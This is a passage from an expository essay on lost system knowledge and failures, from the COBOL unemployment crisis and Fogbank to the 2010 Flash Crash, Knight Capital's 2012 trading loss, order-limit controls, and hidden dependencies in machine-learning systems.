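All of this protection depends on how people use the software, so it can disappear even when the code does not change. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, new weekly claims for unemployment benefits in the United States jumped from 282,000 to about 3.3 million the next week and 6.6 million the week after, by the Labor Department's first counts. Many states processed claims on old mainframes with programs written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly appealed for volunteers who knew it.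 Claimants who could not use the websites phoned instead, and the staff who normally sorted out problems by hand could not keep up.

At the same time, Congress extended benefits to self-employed people, whom the state programs had not covered, and wanted to replace more of workers' lost wages. Officials warned that many state systems could not quickly calculate a different supplement for each worker based on past pay. Congress settled on a flat supplement of $600 a week, which left many people with more than they had earned at work.

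The surge in claims is weak evidence of lost comprehension, because a system that its staff understand perfectly can still fail under more than twenty times its normal load. Florida's new unemployment system, which replaced the old one in 2013 at a cost of more than $77 million, also failed badly. The historian Mar Hicks argued that the trouble in New Jersey lay in the newer website through which people applied, not in the COBOL behind it. The flat $600 is better evidence, because the obstacle there was changing a calculation quickly and predictably. But a shortage of programmers and testing time would have slowed even a state that understood its code well.

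### Fogbank and the ingredient nobody knew about

An organisation that tries to recover what its former staff knew may find that even they did not know everything. The clearest example is a secret material code-named Fogbank, used in some US nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989, and the government later dismantled the production facility.

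In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. NNSA recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks. It considered a cheaper, easier-to-make substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In a review of an earlier warhead, NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

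The new facility opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process. In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, was not ready until September 2008. The overrun came to $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

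The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes the cause, drawing on a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank was purer than the original plant's. But the warhead needed an impurity in the original material, which subtly altered the material's structure. A later manufacturing step relied on that altered structure, although nobody had documented, tested or controlled it. The bank in the earlier example relied on the order of the payment list in the same way.

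NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. It blamed its difficulties on the closure of the plant and the retirement of experienced staff, in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). GAO and NNSA disagree about how much knowledge had been lost, but neither account explains the impurity. The agency could have kept every written instruction and still failed, because the original makers did not know the impurity mattered and the instructions left it out. Retired staff could have helped with technique but, for the same reason, could not have told the agency that the impurity was needed.

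Missing knowledge accounted for only part of the $69 million. GAO blamed much of the trouble on poor risk management, and noted that the delay in opening the facility was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead.

The new engineers eventually understood Fogbank better than its original makers had. They worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount. They could do this because they had tests that detected faulty batches, and the time and money to find out what had gone wrong.

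### Using AI to read old code

Software has an advantage over Fogbank because its owner usually still has the complete code. Parnas once asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student had to examine every routine so closely that he suggested some changes, although he was not looking for bugs, and the program ran again. Documenting code this way takes a lot of labour, and a large agency may own tens of millions of lines, but language models can read code far faster than a student can.

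IBM and other vendors sell AI tools that explain COBOL programs and translate them into newer languages. In February 2026, Anthropic advertised that its coding agent could help firms modernise COBOL in quarters instead of years, and IBM's share price fell by about 13% that day. The fall shows what investors expected, but it doesn't measure what the tool can do.

In 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley reported that a tool it had built on OpenAI's models had gone through nine million lines of old code and saved its developers 280,000 hours. The tool describes the code in plain English, and programmers use the descriptions to write a new version. The figures are the company's own. They measure how much work was done, not how accurate it was, so they don't show whether the descriptions are wrong about rare cases.

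A translation of a program is easier to check than an explanation of it. A firm can run the old and new programs on several years of real records and compare every output. Matching outputs are good evidence that the translation handles ordinary cases, but it may still fail on a combination of inputs that the old records don't contain. Nobody has to understand either program to make this comparison, so a firm can translate its COBOL into Java and still have a program that nobody understands. To test whether an AI's explanation has restored any understanding, the firm would have to ask programmers who have read it to predict the effect of a change, then make the change and see whether they were right.

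Some of the missing knowledge is not in the code either. A model can be used to find that the disability program lists payments by claim number, but the program's code alone cannot show that a bank depends on that order. Finding that out would require the bank's code or somebody who remembers the day the payments failed.

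## 2010: the Flash Crash, a market failure that no single firm had designed

The disability agency and the bank could have prevented their failure by comparing programs. Trading firms cannot easily do that, because they compete and keep their programs secret. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, many firms' programs reacted to one another, and the US stock market fell 5 to 6% in four and a half minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. No news explained either movement. Each firm may have understood its own program well, but nobody knew how all of them would behave together.

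### The contract and the traders

The trouble started in the E-mini, a contract on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. When the contract expires, the buyer and seller settle the difference between the agreed price and the index in cash. At $50 per index point, one contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. A fund that owns shares can protect itself against a fall by selling E-minis, because if prices drop it gains on the contracts roughly what it loses on the shares. E-mini prices usually move first and share prices follow.

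Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment. Market makers buy from people who want to sell now and sell to whoever comes next, at a slightly higher price. They try not to hold many contracts, because a fall in price could wipe out what they earn. High-frequency traders do something similar with programs that trade many times a second. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) sorted more than 15,000 E-mini accounts by their trading patterns and classified only 16 as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounted for about a third of the volume in the three days before the crash, but no rule required them to keep buying when prices fell.

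An investor who wants to sell a very large position usually uses a sell algorithm, a program that splits the sale into small orders. The program is often set to sell faster when trading volume rises, on the reasoning that a busy market can absorb more.

### May 6, minute by minute

Two US regulators investigated the crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures contracts such as the E-mini, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading. Their staff published a joint report on September 30, almost five months after the crash. According to the report, traders were already nervous about European government debt, prices were falling, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual.

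At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings. It had set its algorithm to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar number, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took price and time into account.

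High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs bought some of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs profit from price differences between markets by buying in the cheaper one and selling in the more expensive one, so they bought E-minis and sold shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. At about 2:41, the high-frequency traders began to sell the contracts they had accumulated, and the price dropped quickly.

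With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders traded largely with one another, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By 2:45:28, buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of the company that runs the exchange, told a Senate committee that just before then, sales of only 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second.

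Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds because waiting stop orders would have moved its price by more than six points. Stop orders are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading resumed with an auction, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

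Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price movements, so that staff could check whether the data was wrong or something terrible had happened. This was sensible for each firm, but when many firms paused together, they removed most of the remaining buyers. Some market makers had to keep a price posted at all times, and they met the requirement with offers they never expected anyone to accept, such as buying at one cent or selling at $100,000. Orders to sell at any price now reached those offers to buy. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

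The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Trades closer to the 2:40 price stood, even if the investor had sold at a 59% loss.

### How the selling fed on itself

The sell algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. When traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without any new buyers, and the algorithm sells faster. Kyle (2014) described this feedback in lecture slides titled *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*.

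Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. The algorithm starts by selling 9% of that, or 900. Let *m* be the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within the minute, including the original sale. The next minute's volume is then 10,000 plus *m* times the algorithm's sales, and so:

next minute's sales = 900 + 0.09 × *m* × this minute's sales

| Minute | *m* = 1 (no reselling) | *m* = 6 | *m* = 12 |
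|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |

With no reselling, the algorithm's sales level off at 989 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, sales level off at about 1,957 a minute. If each changes hands more than about 11 times (1 ÷ 0.09), sales never level off and keep rising until the algorithm completes the order. In the real market, *m* varied from second to second and other investors' trading changed too.

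The 9% rule is one line long, and whoever wrote it could explain it fully. But its effect depends on *m*, which depends on other firms' programs. The rule also doesn't include price, so a collapse in price did not slow the algorithm. A minimum price would have limited the damage even if nobody had thought of the feedback.

### Why the experts still disagree

The joint report attributed the crash to a large, fast sale in an already fragile market. When the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The exchange objected to the emphasis on the seller, Waddell & Reed, whose order was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume.

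The timing is also a problem for the regulators' account. Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. A sale of that size was therefore not enough to make the market fall, and the explanation also has to account for why buyers were missing at 2:45 and present a few minutes later.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined how much risk the fast traders would bear. The 16 high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The order for 75,000 contracts was far more than they could absorb. The high-frequency traders' buying and selling had much the same statistical relationship to price changes during the fall as on the three previous days. In a 2010 draft of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded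 that these traders did not start the crash but made it worse. The two findings are compatible, because behaviour that is harmless on a normal day can do damage when there are few other buyers. Someone who had studied these programs only in calm markets could therefore have described them accurately and still not foreseen the crash.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers, studied the role of arbitrageurs, who normally connect a seller in one market with buyers in others. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017), a summary of the research, reports that prices for the same shares drifted unusually far apart across exchanges seconds before they collapsed, which suggests that arbitrage had weakened. If so, Waddell & Reed was selling only to buyers in its own market. The E-mini later became more than 1% cheaper than a fund tracking the same index, a gap that arbitrageurs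 would usually exploit within moments. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, gives the researchers' estimate that selling in these conditions cost Waddell & Reed between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

This explains the missing buyers better than the size of the order does, but it doesn't explain why arbitrage weakened. The abstract of the published paper, *The Flash Crash*, calls the evidence for the mechanism "suggestive". Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause was still not understood.

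In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader whom the joint report had not mentioned, with manipulating the E-mini and contributing to the conditions behind the crash. He had used spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to give a false impression of how much others wanted to sell. US authorities alleged that his orders made up 20 to 29% of all offers to sell for more than two hours on May 6. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 (CFTC, 2016), and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020. By then, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

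Sarao's guilt does not settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate study with the same main title, examined every E-mini order, millisecond by millisecond. They found the imbalance that Sarao was accused of creating, but his orders were well above the prices at which people were trading, and imbalances that far from current prices had almost no effect on later ones. A finance professor working for the government had reached the opposite conclusion about such imbalances. Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao was the cause, and found the regulators' original account consistent with the data. They also conceded that they could not rule out an indirect effect, in which other firms' programs detected the distant orders and slower investors left the market as a result.

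Better records settled some narrower questions. Nanex, a market data company, argued that Waddell & Reed's algorithm had never sent orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records and found that half of the firm's orders were market orders, which execute immediately.

The larger dispute is harder to settle because nobody can run May 6 again without Waddell & Reed or without Sarao. Aldrich and colleagues pointed out that researchers also lack the specifications of the programs that were trading. They have a record of what each program did, but not the rules that would show what it would have done in other circumstances. Experts agree on the thin market, the large order and the sequence of events to within a second, and their explanations overlap, but they disagree about which of these factors were necessary for the crash. A regulator would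 need to know that to predict the next one.

### Limits that do not need an explanation

The five-second pause depended only on prices and waiting orders, so it could work without anyone at the exchange knowing about Waddell & Reed, Sarao or the state of arbitrage. Most accounts credit the pause with ending the fall in the E-mini. Aldrich and colleagues were less sure, because reports of trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery began. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again, though the researchers called this idea preliminary and thought the pause might have been necessary for this to happen.

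Regulators changed the rules before the dispute was settled. The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a large fall, but they did not trip on May 6. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the market fell slightly less than that. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. Under the rules that took effect in 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The two smaller thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

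In June 2010, exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares for five minutes after a 10% price move. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, so price bands replaced this rule from 2013. A band blocks trades too far above or below a share's average price over the past five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays stuck at one edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture could not have fallen to a cent in three minutes, although it could still have fallen a long way in steps as the average moved down. The SEC also banned the token one-cent offers and required brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange.

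### August 2015, March 2020 and April 2025

The bands had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. Trading paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade as a single share. Market makers price such a fund by adding up the value of its holdings, which they cannot do reliably when some of the holdings have not opened or are halted. They therefore pulled back from trading, and the funds fell further and hit their own bands. Two large funds that both track the S&P 500 fell by about 8% and 26%, while the index fell by little more than 5%. Some funds then hit the upper edge of their bands as they recovered, and halted again.

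The bands did prevent one-cent trades, but they also interrupted the arbitrage that keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right about 2010, a safeguard was now contributing to the same weakness that had helped cause the Flash Crash. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause.

The market-wide circuit breakers first tripped under the new rules in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading stopped for 15 minutes on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. On the first three of those days the market closed lower than it had been when the halt began, and on March 16 it finished down 12%. The halts gave investors time to think and brokers time to collect money from clients, but the reason for selling remained. An industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended. No day's decline reached the 13% threshold, and the market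 did not collapse and rebound within minutes as it had in 2010. However, people knew why shares were falling in March 2020, so these halts are weaker evidence than the five-second pause of how well a limit handles a failure that nobody can explain.

In April 2025, new US tariffs caused the S&P 500 to fall about 10.5% in two days, its worst two-day fall since March 2020. Neither day's loss reached the 7% that triggers the market-wide circuit breakers, so they did not halt trading. On the next trading day, April 7, a false report that the government might delay the tariffs took the index from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, and it fell back when the White House denied the report. The breakers trigger only on falls, so they could not have stopped the rally, however fast prices rose.

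### When the limit causes the trouble

A known threshold can also change how people trade before prices reach it. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on its first day, January 4, and again on January 7, less than half an hour after the opening. That day, the loss reached 7% about a minute after trading resumed from the 5% pause. Investors who feared being unable to sell had hurried to sell first. The regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" and suspended the breaker after four days.

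The US thresholds are further from normal daily movements and further apart, which probably helps. The working group found little sign of a magnet effect in March 2020, although its members came from the exchanges and firms that run the system. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold, increasing the chance of a halt. To set the threshold well, a regulator therefore needs to understand how traders will respond to it, even if the breaker can work without anyone knowing what caused the crash.

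Price bands also depend on software. On June 3, 2024, the system that distributes prices for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange published faulty bands. Its operator said a new software release may have caused the error. Trading paused in dozens of shares, and Berkshire Hathaway's main shares appeared to fall from more than $600,000 each to $185.10. The operator switched to a backup site that was still running the old version, and the exchange cancelled the mistaken trades.

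## 2012: how Knight Capital lost $460 million to code it had stopped using

Going back to the old version of the software solved the problem in the 2024 incident. When Knight Capital, a US brokerage, tried the same remedy on August 1, 2012, it sent even more unwanted orders to the market. In about 45 minutes that morning, Knight bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. The Flash Crash had involved many firms' programs, but this failure lay in Knight's own software, and Knight had all the code.

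The main public account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### How a router lost its counter

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, automatically sent orders to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wanted to buy 1,000 shares, SMARS received a "parent" order for 1,000 from another Knight system and divided it into "child" orders, perhaps 400 shares for one exchange and 600 for another, depending on where there were sellers. Once Knight had bought 1,000 shares, SMARS had to stop sending child orders.

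SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. A counter in its code added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order with the right setting could still start it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete, but Knight did not retest it and so did not discover the fault.

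In 2012, Knight wrote new SMARS code so that it could take part in an upcoming New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" sent an order to the exchange's program on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

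Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

None of these steps would have caused the loss on its own. The broken function could do nothing unless an order started it, and reusing the flag would have been safe if Knight had deleted the old code everywhere. If the programmers had chosen a new flag, the missed server would probably have mishandled some orders without starting Power Peg. The people who moved the counter in 2005 could not have known that somebody would reuse the flag seven years later.

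### August 1, 2012

At 8:01 a.m., orders for pre-market trading caused an internal Knight system to start e-mailing a group of employees. The e-mails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Even someone who read them might have found the wording reassuring, since Knight had meant to get rid of Power Peg.

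When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS. From 212 parent orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per order.

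Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would need to buy them back. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Heavy buying raises a price and heavy selling lowers it, so Knight was likely to lose money when it reversed these trades.

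During the 45 minutes, Knight's engineers tried to fix SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers went back to the old code, and because incoming orders still carried the flag, Power Peg started there too.

Returning to the last version that worked is a standard response when new software causes trouble. The old version had run without incident in July, but only because no orders with the flag were reaching it. When the engineers restored it, flagged orders were coming in.

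Removing the new code is the clearest sign that Knight no longer understood its system. The engineers did it deliberately to fix the problem, but they made the problem worse because they were wrong about what the old code would do. The earlier mistakes are weaker evidence, because a technician who knows a system perfectly can still forget to copy a file, and busy people ignore e-mails.

But whoever planned Knight's new code still knew about Power Peg, because they intended to delete it. Different people and systems at Knight held most of the facts needed to diagnose the problem, and the staff could probably have put them together from the source code in a few quiet hours. They had only minutes, the shortage of time that Wiener had worried about.

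### Why nothing stopped the orders

With a safeguard that cut SMARS off from the market when its trading became obviously abnormal, Knight could have limited the loss without understanding the fault.

Most of Knight's checks applied before an order reached SMARS, so they examined the 212 customer orders, which were fine, and not the millions of orders SMARS sent out. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. SMARS limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best market price, but this limit did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were.

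Trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order went into an internal account called the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. The surplus trades from Power Peg collected there, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working limit of $2 million would have stopped the trading in about one second, and a limit of $100 million in about 40 seconds. If Knight had lost the same proportion of $100 million as it lost of $6.65 billion, the accident would have cost about $7 million. These figures are rough because the positions grew at an uneven pace.

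Senior staff saw positions growing in the 33 Account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades were made. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. When trading was heavy, its figures were late and inaccurate. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from.

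The engineers could have disconnected SMARS anyway, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to, and disconnecting it would also have held up genuine customer orders. That harm was obvious, while the growing loss was hard to read on a delayed screen, which may be why they kept looking for the cause. An automatic limit would have spared them the decision. Knight knew how to build one, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down when their losses passed a set amount.

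### The rule Knight was supposed to be following

A regulation already required such limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. Market-wide halts stop everybody's trading, but this rule makes each broker restrain its own. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

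- reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. Its first assessment listed the controls Knight had and confirmed that each one worked, so it could not find missing controls. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. The staff responsible for later reviews disagreed about whether some of them had to judge the controls or only confirm that the controls existed. They also spent much of their time correcting Knight's written description of its systems, which left out an important trading desk until July 2012.

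Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied. He had not noticed the difference. Eight senior employees had signed similar wording.

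Somebody still has to understand a system well enough to know where an external limit belongs. Knight's reviewers would have had to recognise that SMARS could create orders no customer had placed. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, its first penalty under the rule. Announcing it, SEC official Daniel Hawke said brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm.

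### The objection from hindsight

The SEC listed several things that could have prevented the accident: a second technician's check in 2012, a procedure for acting on the e-mails, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. John Allspaw, an engineer who worked on large websites, objected to explaining accidents this way in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap. He followed the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argued that lists of what people failed to do describe "a reality that did not happen". Such lists leave out why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

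Once investigators know how an accident ended, they can pick out the decisive moments, but the people involved saw those moments among hundreds of others that looked the same. Allspaw asked what had made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, whether the e-mails had also been sent on earlier days when nothing was wrong, and why the engineers thought removing the new code would help. The SEC order does not answer these questions. Allspaw also suspected that people judge Knight's precautions by the size of its loss, and asked whether they would think the same of a firm that had lost $1,000.

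He is right about the engineers. An instruction to retest Power Peg in 2005 would have helped only a firm that already suspected Power Peg, and a large firm has thousands of pieces of old code it might retest. The SEC published no testimony from the people who did the work, so any account of what they understood, including the reading of the failed fix above, is an inference from what they did.

The hindsight objection is much weaker against the missing limit. One reader replied to Allspaw that the SEC had required independent risk limits before the accident, so no hindsight was involved. Setting a cap on the firm's total position also doesn't require guessing which piece of code will fail. Allspaw answered that the rule requires only "appropriate" thresholds, and that ten firms would define "appropriate" in ten different ways. But Knight had no firm-wide threshold that could block orders,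 not even a debatable one. Allspaw wrote that the SEC's section on capital thresholds had little value for explanation or prevention, and he seems to be wrong about prevention.

Richard Cook, a physician who studied how complex systems fail, raised a different problem, hindsight bias, in a comment on the post. Experiments show that people who know an outcome are still influenced by it when they judge earlier decisions, even after being warned. If so, interviews with Knight's engineers would have produced a fuller but still biased account.

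### Order limits since Knight

Brokers with working limits have still had accidents. On August 20, 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned provisional options orders into live ones, all priced at $1, and sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges. Goldman's circuit breakers tripped and blocked outgoing orders because there were too many, but an employee then lifted several of the blocks. The SEC (2015) found that staff responsible for the breakers did not fully understand the firm's policy on them. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), the employee believed he had the authority to do so, and no one objected.

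A limit can also be too high to matter. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that Merrill Lynch capped orders in one stock at 5 million shares, when only about 79,000 changed hands on a typical day. An order 63 times a normal day's trading could pass. The firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

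The best-documented later case happened at Citigroup's London business on May 2, 2022. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives a minute-by-minute account. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600, or $444 billion in all.

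The trader checked the value on the screen. The system could not get the index price that morning, so it multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other boxes showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them. A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all with one click.

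The hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, behaved differently:

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the order before anyone noticed the mistake. Not all of the remainder was sold, because the selling program spread its trades over the day and the trader spotted an odd position after 11 minutes, then cancelled the rest about three minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss. The comparison is loose, since Citigroup's accident began with a typing error and Knight's with faulty code, but it suggests that even badly arranged limits can greatly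 reduce losses.

Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order. It would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order, but nobody had installed it in London. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest British financial firms, adds that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time but never tested how an order passed through several of them.

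The people monitoring the trades did worse than the automatic blocks. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering team was answering clients' questions about why the market had fallen and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup. Another team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, did not e-mail a warning until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

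Regulators have since found progress but also similar faults. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten trading firms examined had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. At some firms, nobody was clearly responsible for those checks, and some compliance staff did not understand well how they worked. In 2026, the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities over controls that included a volume limit set too high. Until July 2025, the firm also had no adequate system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*.

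Enforcement cases make order limits look less effective than they are, because the mistaken orders that limits block rarely become public. But firms still have accidents of this kind. In November 2026, the FCA told banks to strengthen their trading controls after failures had left them with positions they never meant to take, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*. Some of the failures also left monitoring gaps that the banks had not detected.

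## 2014 to 2026: hidden dependencies and late-found faults in machine-learning systems

Given a few quiet hours, Knight's engineers could probably have found their fault by reading the source code. Reading the code may not be enough to find a fault in a machine-learning system, even if every line is clear, because the system's behaviour also depends on data. A spam filter's code might only multiply each word's count by a weight, add the results, and block the message if the total is high enough. The weights come from training on past e-mails, so the code alone does not show which messages the filter will block.

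Engineers at Google described this problem in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), and at greater length in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They argued that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus others of their own that arise between the parts of a system and are hard to see in any one piece of code. The same problems appear in reports AI companies published in 2025 and 2026 on their training pipelines, meaning the code, data, settings and infrastructure that produce, test and serve a model.

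### Why changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues pointed out that separate modules of the kind Parnas wanted are difficult to build with machine learning, because people use it precisely when they cannot specify the behaviour they want without data. Training mixes the inputs, so changing one input or setting alters the effect of the others. They called this entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

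Suppose a model predicts how far a river will rise from the rainfall at two gauges, A and B. Both gauges report in centimetres above or below average, with a standard deviation of 1. The same storms usually reach both, so their readings have a correlation of 0.8. The true relationship is:

rise = 3A + 2B

With enough data, training finds the weights 3 and 2. Then the owner closes gauge B, and engineers retrain the model on A alone. When A records an extra centimetre of rain, B's site gets an extra 0.8 cm on average, so the model credits A with that rain as well:

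new weight on A = 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6

The weight on gauge A has risen by half, although neither the gauge nor the river has changed. The model still works well. The variance of the river's rise is 3² + 2² + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 22.6, and the part that A cannot predict is 2² × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44, or about 6%. The engineers could reasonably conclude that closing gauge B did no harm.

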